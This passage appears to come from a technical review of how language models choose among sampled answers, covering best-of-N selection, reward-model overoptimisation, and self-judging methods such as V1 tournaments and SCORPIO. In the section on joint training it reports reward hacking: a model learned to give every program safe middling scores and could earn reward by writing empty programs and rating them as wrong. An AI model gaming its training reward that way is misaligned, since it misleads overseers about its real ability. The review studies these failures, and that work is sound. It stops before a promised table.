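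With unlimited attempts, the system would return a correct program 72% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time, while the oracle would approach 100%. More sampling still raises accuracy in this model, and it stops being worthwhile only because wrong programs carry a penalty. In the paper's experiments with real programs, when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models plotted. That limit comes from the verifier's false positives. A proof checker has none, so attempts could continue until it accepts a proof.

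### A weakly correlated score

Many selectors score each answer and pick the one with the highest score. How well this works depends on how closely the scores follow the answers' true quality. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) prove a simple formula for the case where scores and quality are both normally distributed (follow a bell curve).

Let G be an answer's true quality and P its score. Put both on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If G and P are jointly normal, then

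G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

where Z is random noise, also with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that is independent of the score. The selector looks only at the scores, so its choice reveals nothing about Z, and the noise in the chosen answer still averages 0. The expected quality of the choice is therefore

E[G of the chosen answer] = ρ × E[highest of N scores]

An oracle would pick the answer with the highest true quality. Since G and P have the same distribution, the oracle's expected result is the same expression without the ρ.

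| Answers sampled | Oracle | Score with ρ = 0.5 | Score with ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.81 |

However many answers are sampled, the selector recovers exactly a share ρ of the gain that a perfect choice would give over a random one. That gain grows with the number of answers, so the gap, which is the remaining 1 − ρ of it, widens even though the selector's own results improve. With ρ = 0.25, the gap grows from 1.15 standard deviations with 10 answers to 2.43 with 1,000. The growth is slow because the expected maximum of N normal draws rises roughly as √(2 ln N).

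Sampling many more answers can make up for a selector's poor score. With ρ = 0.5, it takes nearly 600 answers to match what an oracle achieves with 10. For very large pools, matching the oracle's result from N answers takes about N to the power 1/ρ². Reddy M and Karmakar warn that this approximation greatly overstates the number needed for small pools, and in this example it would give 10,000.

The assumption that scores are normally distributed matters most at the extremes, because a selector with a large pool picks its answer from there. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compares the true scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts with a normal distribution and finds clear departures, particularly in the tails. When answers are simply right or wrong, their scores aren't normally distributed at all, and even an oracle can't score higher than a correct answer.

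When the assumption fails, correlation can make a verifier look better or worse at choosing answers than it is. In one of Reddy M and Karmakar's artificial programming tasks, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 32% of a perfect verifier's result at 4,096 samples. Real language models judging code had a correlation of only about 0.12 but achieved 74% with 32 samples, because they ranked the best programs well even though their scores were a poor linear fit. Reddy M and Karmakar got much better predictions from a version of the formula that uses only the order of the scores. That makes sense because squaring positive scores, for example, can change their correlation with quality but not which answer comes top.

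### Agreement across questions and within them

The only correlation useful for selection is the one between scores and true quality among answers to the same question. People usually pool the answers to many questions and report a single correlation. A judge can do well on that measure by giving higher scores to answers on questions that tend to be answered well, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same question.

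*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidate responses, three from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5, an outside judge, scored each response from 0 to 100. Stored reference scores served as the ground truth, though they only estimate quality.

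The correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 across all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the response that GPT-5 scored highest recovered 21.0% of the possible improvement over a random choice. This method picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

The gap between the two correlations comes from how much the prompts differ. Differences between prompts account for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the correlation between prompt averages and the correlation within prompts:

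overall r = √(0.74 × 0.81) × r between prompts + √(0.26 × 0.19) × r within prompts

The second term is 0.22 × 0.27, or about 0.06. The other 0.41 of the 0.47 comes from agreement about which prompts had better responses overall. Even if GPT-5 could not tell apart responses to the same prompt, the overall correlation would still have been 0.41.

The normal formula predicts a recovered share of 27%, somewhat above the actual 21%. Ties probably explain part of the shortfall. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt received the same score, so the choice was often a random pick among tied responses.

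Asking GPT-5 to compare two responses directly avoided many of these ties. On 7,000 pairs, the recovered share rose from 21.1% with separate scores to 61.2% with direct comparison, although 500 of the pairs were very easy because they included a deliberately bad response. But when Landesberg compared all four responses with one another and accounted for the tokens used, direct comparison did worse than separate scores.

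Adjusting the scores to match the reference scale while keeping their order raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average across five judges, but left the recovered share almost unchanged.

The same five judges scored a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
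| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Stronger judges can do much better than 21%. For every judge, the recovered share is fairly close to the correlation within prompts and well below the overall correlation. Llama 3.3 70B wrote three of the four candidates, so its row comes closest to self-evaluation. It has the lowest recovered share, but it may just be the weakest judge.

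The choice of candidates also has a large effect on both the correlation and the recovered share. Adding a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt's candidates raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovered share from 21.0% to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at separating the four real candidates. Samples from a single model are often harder to tell apart than responses from different systems. In a trial with 24 prompts and several samples from one model, Landesberg found an overall correlation of 0.70 but a recovered share of only 2.2%. The exact figure means little with so few prompts, but a model choosing among its own answers has this kind of pool to choose from.

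### When more samples do harm

In the normal model, a larger pool always improves the selector's choice, if slowly. Real selectors can choose worse answers as the pool grows, as Hariri and colleagues found when they ranked answers by mean log-probability. This is an example of overoptimisation, in which selecting too strongly on an imperfect score makes true quality level off or fall.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this systematically. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. They called its scores the gold scores and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then sampled n answers, picked the one that a smaller model scored highest, and looked up its gold score. As n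 increased, the gold score first rose and then fell. It fitted the formula

gold score = d × (α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of picked answers has moved from the distribution of ordinary ones. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.00 with about 150 answers, then falls to 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using pools of up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted when they tested it on pools of up to 60,000.

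Ordinary noise in the scores can't explain the fall, because if a score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher score always means higher expected quality. Something else must go wrong at the top of the ranking. Perhaps a few unusual answers receive very high scores that they don't deserve.

Suppose about 1 in 1,000 of a model's answers is worthless, with a quality of 0, but the scorer gives it a perfect 1.0. Half of the remaining answers have a quality of 0.5 and half have 0.7, and the scorer rates all of these correctly. The mean squared error of the scores is only about 0.001, so the scorer looks very accurate on ordinary samples.

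| Answers sampled | Average quality of the oracle's pick | Average quality of the top-scored answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

The chance that the pool contains a worthless answer rises from about 1% with 10 answers to 63% with 1,000, and the model picks one whenever the pool contains any.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this idea into a general result. They bound how far the top-scored of N answers can fall short of a good comparison method, in terms of the scorer's mean squared error ε² on the model's ordinary answers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

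shortfall ≤ C/N + √(N × ε²)

C is large when the model rarely produces the kind of answer that the comparison method would give. If that method always gives a correct answer, and 1% of the model's answers are correct, C is about 100. The first term shrinks as N grows because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows because a larger pool is also more likely to contain rare answers, and the scorer can be badly wrong on those without raising its average error much. A mean squared error of ε² allows an error of size δ on a fraction ε²/δ² of answers. A pool of N answers is likely to include one of these once N is about δ²/ε², so the largest error in the pool can be about √(N × ε²).

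The best pool size balances the two terms. It grows as ε to the power −2/3, so cutting the scorer's error to a tenth makes the best pool only about 4.6 times as large. Huang and colleagues also prove that the growing term is unavoidable in the worst case, since for any sufficiently large N, picking the top-scoring answer does about that badly on some problems. A scorer may avoid this worst case, even with a large pool, if its errors are spread evenly and not concentrated in a few overrated answers.

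They propose a remedy called InferenceTimePessimism, which limits how strongly a high score can favor any one answer. It works as follows:

1. Sample N answers and score them.
2. Find a cut-off λ at which the average of max(0, score − λ)/β over the pool equals 1. The setting β controls how cautious the method is.
3. Go through the answers in random order and accept each with a probability proportional to its score minus λ, or zero if the score is below λ. Return the first one accepted.

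In the example above, setting β to 0.1 puts the cut-off at about 0.50. The answers with a quality of 0.7 become twice as likely as before, and the worthless one becomes five times as likely, rising from 0.1% to only 0.5%. The average quality is therefore about 0.70 however large the pool gets, compared with 0.26 when picking the top score from 1,000 answers.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right β, this method has the best possible worst-case guarantee, up to constant factors, and that the guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. But the right β depends on the scorer's error and on how often the model produces good answers, and a user may know neither.

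Their experiments suggest that the cautious method helps mainly when the reward model is poor. They used Phi-3-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, to answer GSM8K questions, and separate reward models to score the answers. With the weakest reward model, picking the top-scoring answer out of 8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest, picking the top-scoring answer raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious method raised it by 12.4%. The comparison somewhat favors the cautious method, because they report its results for the best value of β but used all 8,192 answers when picking the top score.

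Better scorers also delay the decline, but improving them takes a lot of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* reports the highest true score reached before overoptimisation sets in, for reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. That peak gain rises roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Across this range, the data grows 500-fold but that square root rises by only about 40%.

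## How well does a model choose when it reads and judges its own answers?

A model can also choose by reading its answers. It gets a new prompt with the question and one or more of the answers, writes an assessment, and gives a score or picks an answer. This takes more compute than reusing probabilities, but the model can recheck a calculation or trace what a program does, and it may notice that a fluent answer is wrong.

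### One at a time, in pairs and in groups

The simplest method is to have the model rate each answer separately, say from 1 to 10, and pick the highest-rated one. The ratings often bunch together at the top. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming problem for which Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote 16 programs, four of them correct. When it rated them separately, it gave 12 of the 16 the maximum score. At least eight of those 12 were wrong, and the program it ended up with was too slow for large inputs.

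When the model sees two answers at once, it only has to pick the better one, so it doesn't need a consistent scale. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. Rating several answers in one prompt also lets the model compare them, and it takes far fewer calls.

| Method | Calls for N answers | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | N | 16 | 128 |
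| Every possible pair | N(N − 1)/2 | 120 | 8,128 |
| Tournament of pairs (V1) | N to 3N | 16 to 48 | 128 to 384 |
| Groups of four | N/4 | 4 | 32 |

These figures are for one round of judging, except the tournament's, which covers all its rounds. Judging every answer M times takes M × N calls if the model judges them one at a time, and M × N/K if it judges them in groups of K. But a prompt with four answers is much longer than a prompt with one, so comparing total tokens is fairer than comparing the number of calls.

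### An early negative result

*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models are better at choosing among their own answers than at writing them. The researchers sampled four answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7, showed all four to the same model, and asked it to pick the best. They compared its pick with a random one of the four, and the difference is the selection gain.

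They tested 14 models, from the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 to GPT-4-turbo. The questions came from GSM8K, from TriviaQA (general knowledge), from TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and from MT-Bench (open-ended instructions). Answer keys supplied the ground truth for the first two, while other language models graded the answers to the last two. These are some of the selection gains, in percentage points:

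| Model | GSM8K | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | −0.6 | −16.9 | −4.7 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | −5.9 | −1.6 | +0.9 |
| LLaMA-3 70B Instruct | +0.6 | +1.1 | −1.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +1.1 | +2.1 | +0.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | +0.7 | +0.2 | +1.7 |

Across all combinations of model and task, the only statistically significant gains were 3.2 points for LLaMA-2 70B and 2.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo, both on TriviaQA. The average gain was −0.76 points on GSM8K and −0.99 on TriviaQA. The TriviaQA average depends heavily on LLaMA-2 7B, which named none of the four options in about a quarter of cases. Jiang and colleagues scored each such failure as if the model had picked the worst answer. Without that model, the average would be +0.2.

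Another weakness of the experiment is that Jiang and colleagues did not report oracle accuracy. Even a perfect selector gains nothing when all four answers to a question are right or all four are wrong, which is probably common when the answers are sampled at a fairly low temperature. GPT-4-turbo got 93.6% on GSM8K with a random pick, so it could have gained at most 6.4 points. The models' gains were small, but without oracle accuracy we can't tell what share of the possible gain they achieved.

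Jiang and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Using more worked examples in the prompt, or examples with reasoning, made little consistent difference for the LLaMA-2 chat models. Rating the answers separately gave similar results for the two models they tried. Models did much better when the wrong answers were easier to reject, for example when each was replaced with a correct answer to a different question. So the models could do the task, but they had difficulty with plausible mistakes of the kind they make themselves.

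Two older models, Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, did somewhat better, gaining between 4.2 and 6.0 points on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. They learned largely by filling in missing passages, while most language models learn by predicting the next token. Jiang and colleagues suggest that next-token training may be part of the problem, but warn that these models also differ from the others in training data.

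Later work has both supported and qualified this result. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of questions, with each model accepting or rejecting answers one at a time. They measured the share of accepted answers that were correct, minus the share of all answers that were correct. This difference is the selection gain from sampling answers until the model accepts one.

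Models gained least when they checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from a different family of models. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models, which learned to reason at length, gained very little from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models have already done most of the checking while writing. They searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Any errors left after this checking are likely to be ones the model can't easily detect.

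Even so, self-evaluation has some value on longer tasks. In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) had agents restore a missing function in the code of a published machine-learning paper and then rerun its experiments. Going from one attempt to five raised oracle accuracy from 35.3% to 48.2% for a GPT-4o agent and from 31.8% to 42.2% for a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent. Letting the model choose among its own attempts improved accuracy somewhat, but accuracy remained well below the oracle level.

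### A tournament of pairs

Singh and colleagues got considerably larger gains by having models compare answers in pairs. Their method, V1-Infer, uses the format of a Swiss chess tournament, in which players meet opponents with similar records, to avoid judging every possible pair. It works as follows:

1. Pair the answers at random, so that each one takes part in at least one comparison. In each comparison, the model rates both answers from 1 to 10.
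2. Give further comparisons to any answer that has had too few, against opponents with similar scores.
3. Sort the answers by score and compare close neighbors, preferring pairs that have not met before. Repeat this until the budget runs out, then pick the answer with the highest score.

An answer's score is its weighted win rate, where each comparison's weight is the difference between the two ratings divided by 9. Suppose an answer beats one opponent by 9 to 3 and loses to another by 6 to 7. The win has a weight of 6/9 and the loss a weight of 1/9, so the score is 6/7, or 0.86, while its unweighted win rate would be 0.5. The method sets a small minimum weight so a near tie still counts a little.

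The weighting depends on the model being more reliable when its two ratings are far apart. If the model is confidently wrong about an answer, the weighting makes the error worse.

With 16 answers per problem, pairwise judging beat separate ratings for both of the main models that Singh and colleagues tested. On CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, it raised the accuracy of the selected answers from 66.1% to 73.3% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and from 39.4% to 46.1% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The largest gain was 10 points for GPT-OSS-20B on HMMT, a mathematics competition, but that is only three more correct answers out of 30 problems.

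Pairwise judging also did better than separate ratings when both methods had the same number of calls. With a total of 64 calls for writing and judging answers, Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached about 45% on the programming benchmarks with pairwise judging and about 33% with separate ratings.

Most of the tournament's benefit came on hard problems. On a set of 131 LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-OSS-20B solved 99.3% of the easy ones with a single sample. On the hard ones, single-sample accuracy was 40.2%, and the tournament raised it to 63.9%. In one case, only one of 16 programs from Qwen3-4B-Instruct was correct, so a vote could not have found it. When the programs were rated separately, the correct one scored 8 and a wrong one scored 10, but the correct one won its comparisons and came first in the tournament.

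Singh and colleagues also tried the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each issue, then judged them from the issue description and the code changes, without running anything. Its first patch solved 26.3% of the issues, the patch it rated highest when scoring each one separately solved 28.3%, and the tournament winner solved 33.3%. Self-evaluation alone, in the tournament form, therefore solved 21 more issues than taking the first patch.

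### Training one model to write and to judge

The gains so far come from models that had no special training in judging their own work. Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and judge them at the same time, using about 24,000 programming problems. At each training step, the model writes several programs for a problem, and unit tests grade them. The model then rates pairs of these programs and earns a reward when its ratings agree with the tests. This training relies on the unit tests as outside ground truth, but the trained model doesn't need them to choose among new answers.

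The reward for judging a pair is

reward = ½ × sum over both programs of (1 − |v − y|), counting only programs with |v − y| ≤ 0.2

Here v is the model's rating, rescaled from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. Rating a correct program 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1 earns 0.9. Rating both 0.5 earns nothing, but would earn 0.5 without the cut-off of 0.2. Singh and colleagues found that, without the cut-off, the model learned to give every program a safe middling score.

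They also had to prevent another kind of cheating, in which a model can earn an easy reward for judging by writing empty programs and correctly rating them as wrong, so they used only pairs with at least one correct program.

With 16 programs per problem and 32 comparisons, the jointly trained model reached 53.9% on an earlier LiveCodeBench set. A model trained similarly, but to rate each program separately, reached 47.4%. The jointly trained model also beat a model trained only to write programs, even when both used the tournament. Some of that advantage came from better programs, because joint training also raised single-sample accuracy by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two LiveCodeBench sets and by 8.7 points on CodeContests. The higher accuracy after selection is therefore weak evidence that the model had become much better at choosing.

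Learning to judge answers seems to help a model solve problems. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) compares models trained only to solve problems with models trained only to judge their own solutions. The models trained to judge solved problems about as well as the others, and sometimes better, with much shorter reasoning.

### Which mistakes does repeated judging fix?

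A model that judges the same answer twice may give it two different ratings, so it seems natural to judge many times and average the results. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) studied the limits of this approach in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*. They measured a model's ranking error, the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the wrong answer scores at least as high as the correct one. Two correct answers and three wrong ones make six such pairs, so if the wrong answer scores at least as high in two of them, the ranking error is 33%.

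Because ratings vary from run to run, each pair has some probability p of coming out in the wrong order. Let Z be 1 when that happens and 0 when it doesn't. The mean of Z is p and its variance is p(1 − p), so the expected error splits into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

Buvanesh and colleagues call p² the squared bias, because the ideal value of p is 0, and they call p(1 − p) the variance. The variance is low whenever the model orders a pair consistently, even if the order is wrong, but the squared bias is low only when the model is usually right.

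Suppose that in a single judgment, the model gets one pair wrong 30% of the time and another pair wrong 70% of the time. The squared bias is 0.09 for the first pair and 0.49 for the second, and the variance is 0.21 for both. The model then judges each pair several times independently, and the majority decides the order.

| Judgments per pair | Error, first pair | Error, second pair | Average squared bias | Average variance | Average error |
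|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 0.29 | 0.21 | 50% |
| 3 | 22% | 78% | 0.33 | 0.17 | 50% |
| 11 | 8% | 92% | 0.43 | 0.07 | 50% |
| 101 | almost 0% | almost 100% | 0.50 | almost 0 | 50% |

Repeated judging corrects the first pair but makes the error in the second more consistent. In this example, the average error doesn't change, although the rankings become far more stable. A user who checked only whether the model agreed with itself would wrongly conclude that its judgments had improved.

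Buvanesh and colleagues average ratings instead of taking a majority vote, but the result is similar. With enough rounds, the answer the model rates higher on average ranks higher. If most pairs are like the first one, the ranking error initially falls as occasional slips average out. It then levels off because the remaining errors come from pairs like the second one.

### Scoring random groups

To make better use of a limited budget, Buvanesh and colleagues proposed SCORPIO, which judges answers in random groups:

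1. Shuffle the answers and divide them into groups of K, usually four.
2. Show the model one group at a time and have it compare the answers, then rate each from 1 to 10.
3. Shuffle again and repeat, for M rounds in total.
4. Average the M ratings of each answer and pick the answer with the highest average.

With 128 answers and groups of four, ten rounds take 320 calls. Rating the answers one at a time for ten rounds would take 1,280.

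They tested SCORPIO on Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, with 128 answers per question from each model. The questions were mathematics problems from HMMT, the 131 LiveCodeBench programming problems that Singh and colleagues had also used, and 100 puzzles. On the mathematics and puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than the better of two alternatives, the V1 tournament and separate ratings. It also matched the better alternative's best accuracy with 17% to 41% less compute. On the programming problems, all three methods reached similar accuracy.

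One HMMT question shows why comparison helps. The task is to find the smallest possible value of xyz, given three equations in positive numbers x, y and z. The correct answer is 1/576, but a solver who assumes that all three numbers are greater than 1 finds only 576. GPT-OSS-20B gave the correct answer in 45 of its 128 samples and 576 in 67, so a vote would pick the wrong answer. When the model rated one of the wrong solutions alone, it gave it a 10 in 19 of 20 trials. The same solution got a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 trials when the model rated it in random groups of four. Seeing a different answer in the group had led the model to check whether the numbers could be less than 1.

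This depends on the group containing a correct answer. Here, a wrong answer shares its group of four with a correct one about 73% of the time. If only one of the 128 answers were correct, that would fall to 2.4%. Group judging is therefore likely to help least on the hardest questions, where the oracle's late gains occur.

Judging answers in groups rather than one at a time lowered the bias, but on the programming problems groups of eight had a higher bias than smaller groups, perhaps because the model had too much to compare at once.

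The two papers disagree somewhat about how to pair answers for comparison, and neither settles the question. Singh and colleagues found that their tournament scored 76.3% on the 131 LiveCodeBench problems, against 72.5% for random pairs. That is a difference of only about five problems, with pools of 16. Buvanesh and colleagues found that random pairs reduced the variance faster and ended with a similar or lower ranking error. They used pools of 128 and a measure that counts all pairs equally, while selection depends only on which answer comes first.

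### The error that remains

Even with SCORPIO, selected accuracy levelled off well below the oracle's as rounds of judging were added. The selection gap averaged 14.3 points across the six combinations of model and benchmark. Between 10 and 20 rounds, the variance fell by 19% to 28%, while the squared bias changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. By extending the trend in the variance, Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that this share would reach 91% to 99% with unlimited rounds.

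The last figure would be similar for an excellent judge and a poor one. As the number of rounds grows, almost every pair ends up either consistently right or consistently wrong, so the variance nearly disappears and bias accounts for nearly all the remaining error. The size of that error matters more. After 20 rounds, Qwen3.5-4B's ranking error was still 17% on HMMT and 23% on the programming problems.

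A given ranking error also does more damage in a larger pool, because more wrong answers can outrank a correct one. Buvanesh and colleagues ran the V1 tournament with GPT-OSS-20B, and their results fit this pattern. As the pool grew from 8 to 128 answers, the selection gap widened from about 5 to 11 points on the programming problems and from about 6 to 11 on HMMT, even though selected accuracy rose slightly.

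Judging solutions before they are finished can recover some of the loss. Buvanesh and colleagues also had the models rate partial solutions every 2,048 tokens, and dropped the worst quarter each time. With GPT-OSS-20B on the programming problems, this scored 10 points higher than the stronger of two other search methods, one of which used DeepConf confidence scores. It still fell short of the oracle.

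Both models in these experiments are fairly small. Buvanesh and colleagues also tested a more capable one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where agents carry out tasks through a command line. The model made eight attempts at each task and compared summaries of them. Its selected accuracy levelled off about 9 points below the oracle's, and again the variance fell while the bias persisted. Some of that gap may exist because the summaries left out details that a model could have used if it had the full record of each attempt.

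For newer systems, they report only scores from the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 4. Going from one attempt to the best of five adds 13.0 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. These figures are headroom, the gain available from a perfect choice. The benchmark's tests decided which attempts succeeded, and neither model chose among its attempts, so the larger figure for Fable 5.1 doesn't show that it is a worse judge of its own work.

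### Are models worse at judging their own answers?

A model might judge its own answers badly because it favors them or because it has trouble seeing its own mistakes. If it favors them all equally, for example by adding two points to each score, their order stays the same and so does its choice among them. Favoritism matters when the model compares its own answers with those of others. The selection gap widens when the model fails to tell its own correct answers from its wrong ones.

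*Verification Mirage* (2026) measures this failure on questions about medical images. It compares how often six models accepted their own wrong answers with how often they accepted other models' wrong answers. The analysis accounts for some models accepting almost anything and some making more convincing errors. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when the answer was their own. At those ratios, a model that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 37% and 68% of its own.

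A model does not need to recognize its own writing for this to happen. If it mistakes a certain shadow on a scan for a tumor, it will probably make that mistake both when it answers and when it judges the answer.

Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern across their nine sets of questions. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and slightly fewer from other families. The more closely another model's solutions resembled the judge's own, the more likely the judge was to accept the wrong ones. However, stronger models tend to fail only on harder questions, where mistakes are harder for anyone to spot, so part of the pattern could appear even if models had no particular difficulty spotting their own errors.

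The same problem appears in *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* by Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026). They collected 3,872 pieces of step-by-step reasoning about audio clips from six models, and used two other models and human reviewers to label each step as right or wrong. Each of the six models then tried to find the wrong steps in its own reasoning and in the others'. Four did worse on their own reasoning and two did better. The two strongest judges, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1, did worse on their own reasoning by the largest margins.

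This could mean that strong models overlook the same kinds of mistakes when judging as when writing, as Zhao and colleagues suggest. But strong models' mistakes may also be subtler than those in the other reasoning they judge, which comes mostly from weaker models. The comparison doesn't separate these two explanations. It also tests finding wrong steps rather than picking the best answer.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, introduced a control for this kind of problem. They took questions on which a model's own answer was worse than a reference answer and measured how often the model preferred its own. They then replaced its answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and asked it to choose again. If the model picks the worse answer just as often, it is a poor judge of those questions. Only the difference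 between the two rates counts as self-preference.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answer 62.0% of the time. When other models' wrong answers replaced its own, the rate was 19.3 points lower, so ordinary bad judgment accounts for roughly 43 of the 62 points. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction. More remained on MMLU and for some of the bigger models, particularly in the Qwen2.5 family. The results were similar when Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. However, the models are now fairly old, and some results for large models are based on 50 questions or fewer.

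*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), an earlier study of questions with known answers, reports that models mostly favor their own wrong answers on questions they are bad at, and that reasoning before the verdict reduces this tendency. The first finding is consistent with poor judgment being the main cause. Roytburg and colleagues tested the second finding with their control and got mixed results. Self-preference rose in some Qwen models that reasoned first.

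The choice of measure also matters a good deal. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), several models judged one another's answers to medical questions, and every model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. Yet the GPT model Terra scored its own answer 0.75 points lower than the others did, while ranking it above 93.7% of competing answers. A strict judge can give its own answer a low score and still rank it first, so comparing raw scores would wrongly suggest that Terra was biased against itself.

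A model may accept a wrong answer because it wrote it or because the question is beyond it. Either way, the wrong answer stays at the top of the ranking, but the cause affects whether another judge would do better. When Buvanesh and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B judge the answers written by Qwen3.5-4B, the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on HMMT and from 57.0% to 71.6% on the programming problems. GPT-OSS-20B is also the more capable model, so these gains don't show that Qwen3.5-4B was biased toward its own answers.

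A better comparison is with Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model whose squared bias on the programming problems was 0.17, close to Qwen3.5-4B's 0.18. The two still disagreed on 13.9% of the pairs of correct and wrong programs. Gemma alone was right on 7.7% of the pairs, and Qwen alone on 6.2%. A judge of similar ability could therefore avoid at least some of the mistakes that Qwen3.5-4B made about its own programs.

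## On which tasks is a model a better judge than author?

Most questions in these experiments came from mathematics and programming. Other tasks may give a judge less to check. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish computational tasks (such as puzzles and proofs) from factual ones (such as naming a country's capital) and aesthetic ones (such as writing a good story).

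People often expect judging to be easier than producing on all of these tasks, though for different reasons. On computational tasks, the reason comes from the theory of algorithms. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly, where "quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. If the two classes differ, as most computer scientists believe, some problems are quick to check but not to solve. On factual tasks, people often recognize a name in a list when they couldn't have recalled it unaided. On aesthetic tasks, a reader can recognize a great novel without being able to write one. Models seem to share this last ability to some extent. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) found that two small Qwen3 models picked better-than-average stories from their own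 drafts, as judged by GPT-5.2.

### What complexity theory leaves open

Even a proof that P and NP differ would concern how the running time of the best possible algorithms grows as problems get bigger. A language model uses whatever procedures it learned in training, on problems of a fixed and usually modest size. It could have memorized thousands of solutions and still be bad at checking new ones.

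*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to written reasoning. The author of a solution has to find a chain of valid deductions from the premises to the conclusion, while the judge only has to check it. If ten deductions are possible at every point and the solution takes six steps, the author has a million chains to search, but the judge has only six steps to check. However, a judge that is right about each step 95% of the time, with independent errors, would judge all six correctly only 74% of the time.

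The argument also assumes that the solution contains everything the judge needs. In the HMMT problem about the smallest value of xyz, a judge could quickly confirm that particular values of x, y and z satisfy the equations and give 576, but confirming that no smaller value exists may take as much work as solving the problem.

### Gains in mathematics

Song and colleagues measured how much models gain from judging their own answers across several tasks and model sizes. They used base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. With one prompt, the score was the probability the model gave to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". With another, the model reasoned and then gave a score from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept answers that scored at least 8.

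These are the results for the Qwen-2 models on GSM8K. The last column is the relative gap, which is the gain relative to the distance from a perfect score.

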